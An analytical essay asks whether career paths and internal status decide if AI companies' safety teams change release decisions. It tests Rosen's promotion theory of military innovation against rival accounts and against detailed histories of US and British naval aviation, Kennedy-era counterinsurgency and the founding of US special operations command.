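# Do career paths and internal status decide whether safety teams shape AI companies' decisions?

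## The question and the theory behind it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, employ safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. Some safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Others work on alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Their colleagues in research, product and sales have different measures of success, and the two sides sometimes want different things.

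Suppose a new model is two weeks from release. The safety team finds that users can easily talk the model out of its refusals, and asks for another month. The product managers reply that a competitor will launch first. Whether the safety team's objection changes the decision may depend on the strength of the evidence. It may also depend on how senior the safety staff are, how much the company values their work, and how likely they are to lead the company one day.

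Scholars of armed forces have argued over a similar problem since the 1980s. New kinds of specialists, such as naval pilots, bring new ideas of how their service should fight, but they end up in command in some services and remain marginal in others. One influential explanation is that the outcome depends on promotion. If this holds for AI developers too, an outsider could learn more about a company from the careers of its safety staff than from its published promises.

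### How a release decision runs

Procedures for releasing a model differ between companies and change often, but the order of steps is broadly the same. Safety staff, sometimes with outside specialists, test the model for dangerous capabilities and measure how well its safeguards hold. They write up the results in a safety report and compare them with the company's safety framework, its published rules on what it will test and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. An advisory group of senior people from several departments reads the report and recommends release, release with restrictions, or delay. An executive, often the chief executive, then decides. The board may have a right to review or reverse the decision.

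What a safety team finds depends heavily on earlier decisions about time and compute, the processing capacity used to train and test models. Compute is the scarcest item in an AI company's budget. The people who set the launch date and divide up the compute also determine how long and how thorough the tests can be. A team with three days and few machines will find fewer problems, and its report will look reassuring because the testing was limited.

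Safety staff can take part in a company's decisions without holding a deciding post, which is a job with the authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. They may have a right to advise but no formal right to stop a decision (blocking power). Their reporting line, the chain of managers above them, determines who can overrule them.

A safety team has influence when it changes a decision. It can publish reports, run tests and hire people without having any influence. The organisation theorists Salancik and Pfeffer take a similar view of power in general in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*. They concede that power eludes definition but say it is "easy enough to recognize by its consequences".

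It is harder to tell from outside a company whether a safety team changed a decision. Executives may delay a model because servers ran short and then credit the safety review. Outsiders can also miss real influence, because engineers who expect an objection may fix the problem beforehand, leaving no record of the team's effect. The best evidence, which few cases provide in full, is a recorded objection, a later dated decision, and a change of course that commercial or technical reasons do not explain.

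### Rosen's theory of peacetime innovation

The promotion argument comes from the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), which deals mainly with American and British forces in the twentieth century. Rosen asks when a large military bureaucracy makes a major change in how it fights. He defines a major innovation as a new combat arm, or a new way of fighting for an existing arm that alters its relation to the rest of the force. Doing an accepted job better counts only as reform. He treats peacetime innovation, wartime innovation and the development of new weapons as separate problems with separate causes. His argument about careers applies to peacetime, when officers cannot learn from battle that their methods have stopped working.

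The sequence begins with a change in the security environment. By this Rosen means broad shifts in politics, economics or technology, such as America's commitments in the Pacific and the arrival of aircraft, more than intelligence about a particular enemy. Officers explore what the shift implies through war games and other simulations. Some develop what Rosen calls a theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how officers must fight to win it. Its supporters then have to turn it into new critical tasks, the everyday work on which the service judges officers.

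At that point the matter becomes political, because the new tasks compete with the old ones for money and posts, and the members of promotion boards rose by doing the old ones. Rosen therefore assigns the decisive role to senior officers who are already respected by the service's traditional standards. They protect the young specialists and create a path to senior command for officers who practise the new tasks. Change then proceeds only as fast as officers who learned the new work when young rise to command.

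Promotion matters this much partly because able young officers learn from it whether a specialty is safe to enter. It also puts people whose judgement was formed by the new work into decision-making posts, where they help choose their successors. But if nobody intervenes, the promotion system preserves the status quo. Slate reported that when the US Army selects new generals, the officers in charge tend to promote people whose styles and career paths resemble their own.

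Rosen's doubts about rebels and outsiders follow from this. He uses "maverick" for someone who breaks the chain of command to press an idea, as the American airman Billy Mitchell did for air power. Mavericks attract publicity, but they lack legitimacy inside the service and often harden resistance to their ideas. Civilian leaders have authority but do not control the promotions that determine who will command later. Officers can also comply on paper with a vague order to innovate and carry on as before, which is how Rosen explains the US Army's response when President Kennedy pressed it to take up counterinsurgency. He does give outsiders a smaller role in protecting or speeding up a change that has already begun inside the service.

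The theory would apply to an AI company roughly as follows. The changed environment is the arrival of models that can do serious damage. The theory of victory is a claim about what success now requires, for example that a company able to demonstrate control of its models will outlast one that merely ships first. Testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring models in use become critical tasks. The sponsors are people the model builders already respect, probably because they have built models themselves, and the career path leads from safety research to the posts that decide on training runs and releases. Under Rosen's distinction between reform and innovation, adding one more test to a checklist is a reform, while letting a bad result stop a profitable product is an innovation.

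There are good reasons to doubt that Rosen's theory applies to AI companies. Rosen himself warned that his explanations might not fit the Soviet or Japanese armed forces, let alone a private company. An army has to promote its generals from within, whereas a company can hire a head of safety from outside, and a frustrated researcher can leave to join or start a competitor. Officers also wait decades for high command, while OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since 2023, so a career path there may not last long enough for anyone to reach a senior post. But people in a young, fast-growing company can reach the top in a few years, so the mechanism might work faster there.

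Military scholars can also use later wars to judge whether an innovation was valuable, an advantage that researchers studying safety teams lack. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) describes combat as the ultimate audit of a military innovation. A later war showed, for instance, what aircraft carriers were worth. When a safety team stops a harmful release, the harm does not happen, and no later event proves that it would have. Researchers can therefore show that the team changed the decision without showing that it was right to do so.

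### Rival explanations

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) framed the debate and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Rosen's. Posen compared British, French and German doctrine between the world wars. As Griffin (2017) summarizes the argument in *Military Innovation Studies*, innovation depends on the relationship between powerful outsiders and creative insiders, the mavericks. Politicians who fear a foreign threat push a reluctant service to change. They lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, so they need officers with unconventional ideas to supply it.

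Posen and Rosen disagree about British air defence. Posen credits civilian intervention, but Rosen replies that the Royal Air Force had laid the foundations of command, communications and warning before civilians intervened in 1937, so it could absorb radar easily once the technology matured. Both may be partly right, since politicians can add money and urgency to a system that officers have designed. If Posen is right, a regulator or board that wants safer releases should find and back dissenters inside an AI company. Rosen's account implies that such backing will achieve little unless it affects who is appointed.

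Andrew Bacevich and others emphasize rivalry between military services, which shapes the innovations each service pursues and its view of war. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is competition with other developers, which may lead a company to copy a rival's safety rules to reassure customers or to drop its own to keep up.

Much of the recent work starts from culture, including a service's assumptions about what a proper soldier or sailor does. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, whose work Griffin treats as central here, describe three routes to change: senior leaders reshape the culture, an external shock forces the service to adapt, or the service imitates other professional forces. This challenges Rosen's account. A service may promote the new specialists because it already values what they do, in which case counting promotions would record the change without explaining it.

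Adam Grissom complained in a 2006 survey that all four of these schools look at change from the top down and neglect innovation that begins in the units doing the fighting. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German forces used an anti-aircraft gun against tanks, a use that a 1937 army review dismissed. Research on Iraq and Afghanistan has since filled part of the gap, with mixed results. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's finding that excellent improvisation at low levels can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. In a related argument, two US Army authors write in *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that Ukrainian units adapt their drones very quickly, but Ukraine's army as a whole fails to standardise what they learn.

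An engineer at a software company can similarly change the product by quietly fixing a dangerous behaviour before anyone writes a report. A study of formal decisions will miss that change. But the company's rules stay the same, and such repairs may stop when the engineer leaves.

### Why some departments have more say than others

Sociologists approached the question by asking why some departments in an organisation have more power than others. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces this power to the division of labour. According to the theory, a department gains power when it copes with an uncertainty that affects other departments, when its work is central to theirs, and when the organisation cannot easily get the same work done elsewhere. Together, these conditions give it control over things that other departments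 need. Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the theory began with French sociologist Michel Crozier's suggestion that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. The researchers tested the theory on departments in small breweries and packaging factories, and Hickson reports clear results.

Another test, published by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik in 1974, examined the budgets of 29 University of Illinois departments over 13 years. They asked department heads to rate every department's power on an eight-point scale, defining power as the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also counted each department's seats on important university committees. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. This is useful for studying AI companies, where outsiders can sometimes count seats but can seldom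 interview staff. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget even after the researchers allowed for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Resources also followed teaching load less closely in more powerful departments.

In a companion paper from the same year, the pair examined where departments' power came from. The best predictor was the money a department brought in for particular purposes, such as research grants. The share of faculty supported by such funds had a correlation of 0.76 with a department's rated power, compared with 0.62 for the number of graduate students and 0.14 for undergraduate teaching. Power seemed to matter most for scarce resources. Its correlation with the allocation of graduate fellowships, which department heads ranked as the scarcest and most critical resource, was 0.58, compared with 0.15 for summer faculty fellowships.

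After controls for objective criteria, the correlation between rated power and graduate fellowships fell to 0.25. When the researchers instead measured power by seats on the university's research board, the correlation stayed at 0.83. But the board made some of the allocations, so this measure of power partly overlapped with the result.

Later tests of the 1971 theory found mixed support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Crawford (1997), in *Information As a Strategic Contingency*, surveyed library directors at 416 American liberal arts colleges. Directors who thought their library had become more central also thought it had become more powerful. But the theory's variables explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in how the library's share of the college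 budget changed.

Stewart Clegg raised a theoretical objection in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, where he argued that the theory was still open to the older complaint that models of this type neglect the processes of power. The complaint has some force, because somebody has to decide which uncertainty is most pressing, and that choice may itself be an exercise of power.

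Safety teams deal with uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous. If executives worry mostly about whether the next model will beat a competitor's, or whether investors will pay for another data centre, then under the theory power should go to the people who can settle those questions. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* reports this pattern among senior executives, who had more power if they coped with the dominant requirement of their industry. A safety team's power should therefore rise after an accident, a lawsuit or a new law, and fall again as the memory of it fades. The team should also have less power where the company can buy the same tests from a contractor.

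### Four answers to test

If careers and internal status decide whether safety objections affect decisions, companies where safety researchers rise to decision-making posts should change or delay more releases on safety grounds than companies that keep them in a separate department. This difference should last after the person who first sponsored them leaves. A company with safety people at the top whose decisions did not change would count against the idea. This could happen, because a safety researcher who becomes chief executive also has to worry about revenue.

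A simpler explanation is that safety teams shape decisions when they have the power to block a release. A mid-ranking official whose signature is required can stop a release, while a famous adviser without that power cannot. The evidence to look for is whether anyone has refused to sign, whether the refusal held, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody dares to refuse because it would end their career, then influence still depends on how the company handles promotion.

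Perhaps neither career paths nor internal status matters much, and safety teams get their way when the company's leaders already agree with them. This is hard to separate from Rosen's theory, because the leader who believes in the new tasks also promotes the people who perform them. It becomes easier to tell the two explanations apart when that leader leaves or changes their mind. A real career path should survive that change, at least for a while, so if a safety team loses its influence within months, that influence probably depended on the leader.

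The remaining possible cause is outside pressure from governments, courts, customers or investors. If it is the main cause, companies under the same law should behave alike however they treat their safety staff. But outside pressure can also work by giving safety staff more influence, because they keep the company out of trouble. Hills and Mahoney (1978) found a hint of this at the University of Minnesota. In years when money was short, having an outside advisory board was the strongest predictor of extra money for a department or school. It had been a much weaker predictor when money was plentiful. An AI company might similarly respond to a new law by first raising the rank of its safety staff and later changing its releases. The order of events would then be the main clue to what caused what.

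## Naval aviation in the United States and Britain

At the end of the First World War, the Royal Navy led the world in flying aircraft from ships. Twenty years later it trailed the US and Japanese navies, and by 1944 the US Navy was fighting across the Pacific with a fleet built around aircraft carriers. Rosen counts the American case as a success for his theory and the British one as a failed innovation. Both navies had officers with the right ideas, but only the American officers could expect to reach senior command through a career in aviation.

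Between the world wars, the American and British fleets were built around battleships. Most officers wanted aircraft to find the enemy and report where the battleships' shells were landing. A minority thought that planes launched from carriers could destroy an enemy fleet on their own. They could not prove this in peacetime, partly because naval planes of the 1920s could not lift a bomb able to sink a large warship (van Tol, 1997, *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*). Carrier supporters therefore had to make their careers among officers who still had good reasons to doubt them.

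### Moffett and the Bureau of Aeronautics

Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics by an act of 12 July 1921, according to the naval chronology on HistoryCentral, and the Bureau opened that September. Its first chief, Rear Admiral William Moffett, had won the Medal of Honor at Vera Cruz in 1914 and commanded the battleship Mississippi from 1918 to 1921, according to the Destroyer History Foundation. Battleship officers could see him as one of their own, a condition that a sponsor must meet in Rosen's theory.

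*Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) reports that officers at the Bureau set the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the Navy's aviation budget, ran an aircraft factory in Philadelphia, and controlled the training and to some degree the promotion of aviators. Van Tol adds that a separate budget let the officers pay steadily for small but necessary devices, such as the gear that stops a plane as it lands, without defending each one every year.

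Moffett's main decision about careers was to refuse aviators a corps of their own. Some senior officers and congressmen favoured an aviation corps inside the Navy Department, on the model of the Marine Corps. Moffett had served in the old Navy, which kept its engineers in a separate corps, and he regarded that separation as a handicap he would not impose on his friends. *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (Ivy, 1997) shows that he instead kept aviators as line officers, the group from which the Navy chose its ship captains and admirals. By 1925 the only officers who could train as pilots were Naval Academy graduates with three years at sea, although the Navy also taught some enlisted men to fly. The officers were to fly for some years, then return to ordinary duties and be replaced by younger ones.

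The U.S. Naval Institute's *Aviation or Naval Aviation* (1920) also made a professional case for this, arguing that the war had shown pilots were easy to train, whereas using aircraft properly in a fleet battle required a naval officer's trained knowledge. Admiral Robert Coontz, the Chief of Naval Operations, promised in 1921 that aviators "will finally get to commanding ships and commanding fleets". Moffett told a group of aviators that they would not secede from the Navy and, if they were half as good as they thought, would "take it over".

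For several years the promise looked doubtful. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that aviators in the 1920s grew frustrated with their limited careers and lack of commands. The Navy also had more pilots than senior aviation posts to give them.

### Observers and the law of 1926

Most pilots in 1921 were too junior to command a large ship, and most captains were too old to learn to fly. The U.S. Navy therefore created a second qualification, naval aviation observer, for officers who trained to work in aircraft without becoming pilots. The U.S. Naval Institute records that Moffett, who was over fifty, qualified as an observer in 1922 because Congress required it. Other senior officers followed. The scheme gave aviation some members with enough rank to be heard while its pilots were still lieutenants.

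Congress then tied command to the qualification in an act of 24 June 1926. According to HistoryCentral's summary, only naval aviators could command naval air stations, flying schools and flying units, while either aviators or observers could command carriers and seaplane tenders. The act also created an Assistant Secretary of the Navy to promote aviation and set a five-year programme to reach 1,000 usable planes.

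Under this law, a battleship officer could still take over a carrier if he first joined the aviation community, as several ambitious officers did. Will Edwards, in a 2016 history of American carrier operations, puts Ernest King and William Halsey among the latecomers to flying and says that men in this group often took it up to further their careers. This supports Rosen's account of how promotion works, since officers with other options moved towards a specialty once it could advance their careers. King succeeded Moffett at the Bureau in 1933 and commanded the whole US Navy in the Second World War.

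The aviators' career route also survived the loss of its sponsor. Moffett ran the Bureau for nearly twelve years and died in office on 4 April 1933, when the airship Akron crashed at sea. Support from civilian leaders had already weakened. According to HistoryCentral, in 1932 the Navy stopped enrolling new trainee aviators for almost a year, and the Assistant Secretary's post was vacant from that June until 1941. The aviators' prospects did not collapse, which suggests that they did not depend on Moffett's favour or on friends in the administration. They probably lasted because the command rule was law and the Bureau's later chiefs had an interest in keeping it.

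### Reeves and the early carriers

Before he worked with carriers, Joseph Reeves headed the tactics department at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought imaginary battles under detailed rules. The games suggested that a carrier delivers its force in pulses, so the side that gets more planes into the air and strikes first has a large advantage. In 1925 Moffett sent Reeves to sea to test this with the fleet's aircraft squadrons and the experimental carrier Langley, a converted coal ship.

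The number of planes a carrier can use depends a good deal on how its crew handles them on deck. Hone and colleagues describe the routine officers worked out on Langley. After each plane landed over the stern, the crew pushed it forward to the bow and raised a wire barrier behind it, so the next plane could land without hitting those already parked. Once all were aboard, the crew moved them back to the stern for the next launch. Van Tol credits Reeves with solving this handling problem and so making carriers acceptable as working units of the fleet.

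The much larger carriers Lexington and Saratoga took part in the fleet's exercises from 1929. That year Saratoga's planes made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 planes from Lexington did the same at Pearl Harbor. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, observes that the official reports on both exercises focused on operational shortcomings and avoided the larger implication. As late as 1939 King, a qualified pilot, issued guidance warning against using carriers for sustained strikes.

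Before the war, the aviators had a real but limited influence on the Navy's decisions. They changed which planes it bought and how its carriers worked. In 1934, for example, the Bureau ordered a competition for a new dive-bomber because the carrier Ranger was too small for the existing torpedo planes. The Navy had three carriers at the end of the 1920s and seven just before Pearl Harbor. But its plan for a major battle still gave battleships the leading role, and aviators had no power to block that plan.

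### The Royal Navy without its own aviators

Britain merged the flying services of its army and navy into the Royal Air Force (RAF) in April 1918. The naval officers who knew most about flying transferred to it. Until the late 1930s, the RAF owned the aircraft on British carriers and supplied many of the people who flew them. This force became known as the Fleet Air Arm.

This left a would-be naval aviator with two poor choices. In the RAF, van Tol writes, advancement depended on belief in the strategic bomber, a heavy aircraft meant to win wars by attacking the enemy's homeland, and flying over the sea seldom led to quick promotion. In the Royal Navy, flying was secondary to the shipboard duties that led to promotion. The navy had no equivalent of Moffett or Reeves because the men who might have filled those roles now belonged to the RAF.

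The merger also took away money and access. The Royal Navy had to request aircraft from an often hostile Air Ministry, and the RAF opposed raising the number of planes the navy's carriers could hold. British officers could not bypass the ministry and approach senior civilians. Moffett, by contrast, cultivated congressmen, urged prominent people to speak to the President, and supported the 1931 feature film *Hell Divers*.

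Edwards calculates that by 1941 the US Navy had one attack aircraft for every 537 tons of carrier, and the Royal Navy had one for every 1,430 tons. At those rates, a 20,000-ton carrier would hold about 37 American attack aircraft or 14 British ones. Edwards attributes the gap to the Bureau's insistence on aircraft designed for carriers, but part of it has other causes. Britain had built four carriers before anyone understood what they needed, could not afford to replace them, and later gave new ships armoured decks to survive attacks from land-based aircraft in the Mediterranean.

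The British kept inventing despite weak career paths for naval aviators. In 1940 their carriers in the Mediterranean were already using radar to direct defending fighters, a method that Halsey tested and adopted in 1941. After the war the Royal Navy developed the steam catapult, the angled flight deck and the mirror landing aid, and the US Navy, which by then had dozens of aviator admirals, copied all three. The Royal Navy had by that time regained control of naval flying and fought a long war, so these later inventions do not refute Rosen. But they suggest that career paths matter more for getting a whole fleet to adopt an idea than for coming up with it.

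Knowledge of the technology cannot have been decisive, because Britain started ahead of the United States. The effect of promotion is much harder to isolate, since the 1918 merger removed the Royal Navy's experts, aircraft, budget and senior sponsors all at once. Japan's navy, like the American one, kept its own aviators, and in 1941 it gathered its carriers into a single striking force, two years before the Americans did. That fits the view that a navy needs control of its own aircraft, but it does not show how much depended on who was promoted.

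### Mitchell, the war games and the treaty

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the Army airman whom Rosen uses as his example of a maverick, wanted a single independent air force that would have absorbed naval flying. Ivy gives him most of the credit for the Bureau's existence, because his campaign convinced admirals that they must organise aviation themselves or lose it. His most famous demonstration, the sinking of the old German battleship Ostfriesland, cannot have contributed to the Bureau's creation, because it took place on 21 July 1921, nine days after the act that created the Bureau. But his campaign had begun earlier, and it continued until the laws of 1926. Even admirals who cared little for carriers had a reason to treat aviators well if they might otherwise lose them to a rival service.

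The US Army faced the same campaign and reacted differently. Its aviation law came eight days after the Navy's. Both laws followed the advice of the Morrow Board, a presidential panel that rejected a separate air department, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act*. Like the Navy's law, the Army's provided an assistant secretary for aviation and put flying officers in command of flying units. Yet Army pilots kept seeking independence and got it in 1947. They had protected posts, but those posts led only to the top of the Air Corps. Ivy thinks it unimaginable that an Army chief of staff of the period would have told young pilots that they would one day command the main force, as Coontz told the Navy's.

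This comparison is more useful for AI companies than the British one. A company can give its safety researchers their own department, grades and vice-president without giving any of them a route to the posts with authority over releases. Judging by the Army's record, such a department may become both more expert and more separate from the rest of the company.

Another explanation is that evidence from war games persuaded officers, whatever their career prospects. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming at Newport made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific war, and that the Navy had taken most of the key decisions before the college's influence declined after 1933. Reeves was one of the officers the games persuaded. His later career also fits poorly with the promotion theory, because having a sympathetic officer in the top post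 was not enough to produce the next idea. He commanded the US Fleet from 1934 to 1936 and could have ordered studies of how several carriers might fight together, but van Tol found no record of such work at Newport in the 1930s and calls the omission puzzling.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 helped carrier development by restricting battleships and leaving the United States with two unfinished battle cruisers, which it converted into Lexington and Saratoga. Van Tol suggests that without the treaty, a race with Britain to build battleships might have used up the money for carriers. Britain signed the same treaty, so the treaty alone cannot explain the difference between the two navies, although it helped Britain less, which already had four unsatisfactory carriers.

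Hone and colleagues place less weight on any one person or rule. They regard several bodies as critical, including the Bureau, the War College and the General Board, a panel of senior officers that questioned experts in secret hearings before the Navy approved a ship design. The fleet tried out the results at sea. Few of the Board's members were aviators, and some of its conclusions disappointed aviators. In a report for the President, summarised in Time's *Direct Hits*, the Board declared that planes could not exercise control of the sea. But it let aviators present evidence to officers who could act on it.

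A dispute over fighter planes in 1936 shows how the bodies corrected one another. Reeves, as fleet commander, demanded fighters that could destroy enemy planes. Officers at the Bureau disagreed, and Commander Marc Mitscher proposed removing a fighter squadron from each carrier until they had settled the argument. The Bureau did ask manufacturers for a faster, twin-engine fighter in March 1937, but the designs disappointed, partly because commanders in the fleet insisted on a landing speed of only 65 miles per hour. Aviators took every side in this dispute. Promotion had given them a say in such decisions, but they still needed exercises, data and people willing to contradict them.

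### Aviators in command during the war

Jones challenges Rosen most directly, arguing that the decisive factor was what the Navy learned in combat rather than prewar planning or a single visionary. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 disabled the Pacific battleships and made carriers the main weapon by default. The Navy then lost several carriers in 1942 before it worked out how to combine its carriers. The officers Jones credits with pressing for reform include Frank Jack Fletcher, who was not an aviator.

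The battle record is mixed as well. Edwards blames the heavy losses near Guadalcanal in 1942 partly on commanders without flying experience, who launched their planes too late. But Fletcher, who was not a pilot either, commanded at Midway, the most important American carrier victory of that year. Halsey was a qualified pilot, and the aggressive habits that aviators admired led him to err at Leyte Gulf in October 1944, when he chased the Japanese carriers and left an amphibious landing short of protection.

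Rank made a clearer difference in the Gilbert Islands in November 1943. By then aviators commanded the Navy's carrier task forces, the groups of ships that operate together around the carriers. The rule did not extend to the admiral above them, Raymond Spruance, a battleship officer who decided where the carriers went and kept each group in a fixed defensive area. The captain of the carrier Essex wrote afterwards that this gave the enemy a chance to strike and gained nothing. After a similar complaint about Spruance in June 1944, King ordered every non-aviator in charge of a task force to take an aviator as chief of staff.

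### A route that took a generation

| Date | Step | Years since the Bureau opened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1926 | Law reserves carrier command for aviators and observers | 5 |
| 1934 | Reeves, an observer, takes command of the US Fleet | 13 |
| December 1941 | Only two admirals are career aviators | 20 |
| March 1942 | King, who learned to fly in mid-career, holds both of the Navy's top posts | 20 |
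| September 1942 | John Towers, the senior career aviator, heads the Pacific Fleet's air forces, without command in battle | 21 |
| January 1944 | Mitscher, a career aviator, takes over the main carrier force | 22 |
| End of 1944 | About 47 admirals are aviators | 23 |

Officers who had spent their careers in flying were the last to reach senior rank. Hone and colleagues report that the U.S. Navy had 4,112 pilots in 1941, but Edwards counts only two career aviators among its admirals. Mitscher rose at a typical pace. He was a commander at the Bureau in 1937, became a captain and its assistant chief by 1941, and did not command at fleet level until 1944.

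War sped up the final stage. In January 1942 Towers persuaded a congressional committee to raise the limit on aviator admirals from nine to thirty-one by the following year. Edwards notes that their numbers began to grow before carrier operations expanded in 1943, which is the order Rosen's theory predicts. This is weak evidence on its own, because American shipyards were already building the carriers those admirals would command. By the end of the war the shipyards had delivered 17 large carriers, 8 light ones and 77 small escort carriers, so many that the navy was going to need aviators in senior posts regardless of their status in 1925.

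Rosen advises military planners to think twenty or thirty years ahead, and the table supports this advice. An AI company cannot wait that long for its junior safety researchers to reach its top positions. It could copy the observer qualification sooner than any other part of the Navy's solution, for example by requiring anyone who approves releases to have worked on safety testing first. The Navy's rule was effective because captains had to qualify for a command that ambitious ones wanted, and because Congress had written the rule into law, which protected it from the budget cuts of 1932.

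## Counterinsurgency, special operations and drone crews in the US military

Within about five years, American naval aviators gained a respected sponsor, a budget, commands that the law reserved for them and a promised route to the top of the Navy, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Three later communities in the US military had only some of these advantages. Counterinsurgency specialists in the 1960s had a president's support but poor promotion prospects. Congress gave special operations troops a senior command and a budget, against the wishes of the service chiefs. Air Force drone crews had more work than they could handle, but promotion boards passed them over.

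### Counterinsurgency under Kennedy

Counterinsurgency means defeating an armed rebellion, usually by protecting and winning over the population as well as by fighting. President Kennedy addressed it two weeks after his 1961 inauguration in the first of 23 memoranda on the subject, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* (2013). An early order provided for about 3,000 more Army Special Forces soldiers and another $19 million, according to *Instruments of Statecraft*. Kennedy also let Special Forces soldiers wear the green beret, which Army leaders had banned as elitist.

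In January 1962 President Kennedy set up a committee, the Special Group (Counterinsurgency), to promote counterinsurgency across the government. Its members included his brother Robert, the Attorney General, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads. *Managing Global Counterinsurgency* (2012) describes weekly meetings of about two hours, a written doctrine that Kennedy approved that August, and a five-week seminar for senior officials posted to poorer countries. The seminar ran eight or ten times a year, with 40 to 70 people each time. Henry Cabot Lodge delayed his arrival in Vietnam as ambassador by some weeks to attend.

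The Army appeared to cooperate. The editors' notes to Kennedy's *Memorandum From President Kennedy to Secretary of Defense McNamara* show that by January 1962 it had chosen a brigadier general as special assistant for special warfare. In February Kennedy received an 82-page report on the Army's cold-war activities and, according to an aide, read all of it with appreciation. In 1963 the Army issued a manual for counterinsurgency forces. It could do all of this without changing what its promotion boards rewarded. According to Rosen, the Army never made advising a foreign army good for an officer's career. A captain therefore had good reason to prefer commanding American troops to advising a South Vietnamese battalion.

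Rosen contrasts this with airmobility, the use of helicopters to carry soldiers into battle, which the same Army adopted at about the same time. Generals such as James Gavin and Hamilton Howze explored the idea in map exercises and war games and built a career path for the officers who practised it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also pressed for airmobility, but Rosen thinks McNamara's memos only sped up a change that officers had already begun. The comparison is useful because civilians backed both ideas and only one took hold. But it does not isolate the effect of promotion, since helicopters also served the Army's existing aim of finding and destroying enemy units.

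Andrew Krepinevich's 1986 book *The Army and Vietnam* centres on that preference. According to *Managing Global Counterinsurgency*, he argued that the Army failed because it would not give up its traditional concept of war for the work of winning popular support. On this view, advisers' poor prospects resulted from that concept, since boards of conventional officers would undervalue work they did not regard as soldiering. The Marine Corps may have had a similar attitude. Packard (2025) quotes a judgement that only one senior Marine general embraced the mission and that the Corps considered it "Army business".

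*Managing Global Counterinsurgency* rejects Krepinevich's account. Kennedy's officials did not want American ground troops to fight insurgents. Their 1962 doctrine held that the main effort had to be local and that too many Americans could do harm, so they relied heavily on aid, intelligence and police training. By 1965 the government was running 34 police programmes abroad with some 300 advisers. If this account is right, critics have blamed the Army for failing at a role the White House never gave it. But the White House did want more trained military advisers, and Rosen says advising did not help careers.

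Other critics blame the strategy and the setting. Enthusiasts modeled their approach on the British campaign in Malaya, where Britain governed the country and the rebels had little outside help. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that North Vietnam directed and supplied the war in the South, and that the South's own government was corrupt and resisted reform. Saigon fell in 1975 to 18 regular North Vietnamese divisions. Promoting advisers more readily might well have made no difference to that outcome. But promotion bears mainly on why the Army did not adopt counterinsurgency, which is a separate question from whether the strategy could have won the war.

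The programme also depended on President Kennedy's support. Members of the Special Group believed that President Johnson, unlike Kennedy, took no interest in their work, and the group no longer existed by the end of 1966. After the war, the word "counterinsurgency" almost vanished from military doctrine.

Counterinsurgency returned in the 2000s with much better-placed supporters. David Petraeus, an infantry officer who had written his doctorate on the lessons of Vietnam, oversaw a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006, received a fourth star and took command in Iraq. His deputy there, Raymond Odierno, later became the Army's chief of staff. Even so, in January 2012 President Obama announced the end of long nation-building missions with large forces, and the Pentagon stopped sizing the Army for them. Odierno had risen to the top of the Army and could urge it to preserve what it had learned,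 but he did not control the president's strategy or decide which wars to prepare for.

### Congress creates a special operations command

Special operations forces are small units, such as the Army's Special Forces and the Navy's SEALs, that carry out raids and rescues and train foreign troops. According to *Toward a Fifth Armed Service?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the services disbanded many of these units after Vietnam and their funding fell by 95 per cent. In April 1980 a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran ended in a crash at a desert refuelling site that killed eight servicemen. James Holloway, a retired head of the Navy, led an inquiry and found that doctrine for operations involving several services was weak and that no service had a real special operations capability, according to Defense Media Network.

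Congress first insisted on more money for special operations. The budget quadrupled, and the Pentagon spent $9 billion on these forces between 1981 and 1988. Members of Congress were still dissatisfied. SOFREP's *Tragedy of Desert One Creates the Four Tribes* cites problems during the 1983 invasion of Grenada and the services' failure to fix transport for special operations.

Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen then sponsored an amendment to the annual defence bill, which President Reagan signed in November 1986. The amendment put the special operations forces of all the services under one unified command, led by a four-star general (Boykin, 1991). It also created an assistant secretary of defense for special operations, which gave the community a civilian advocate inside the Pentagon (Boykin, 1991). Koren, in *Congress Wades into Special Operations*, adds that the law set up a coordinating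 board in the National Security Council.

Special operations also had its own line in the defence budget, but the services and defence agencies had been managing that money piecemeal and now had to hand control of it to the new command. LMI's *Providing Resources for Special Operations Forces* calls the transfer unprecedented in the Defense Department's history. Before it, a service chief who was short of money for tanks or ships could find it by postponing spending on special operations. After it, service chiefs had much less opportunity to do this.

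The services resisted throughout. The Joint Chiefs opposed the command, and Cohen told Defense Media Network that the services accused Congress of creating a new service. According to SOFREP, the Pentagon wanted a two- or three-star officer in charge. Rank mattered because a four-star commander deals with the service chiefs as an equal, while a two-star has to persuade people who outrank him. The services did win one argument when a House proposal to make the command the equivalent of a fifth armed service failed. Special operators therefore remained in the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marines, which continued to promote them.

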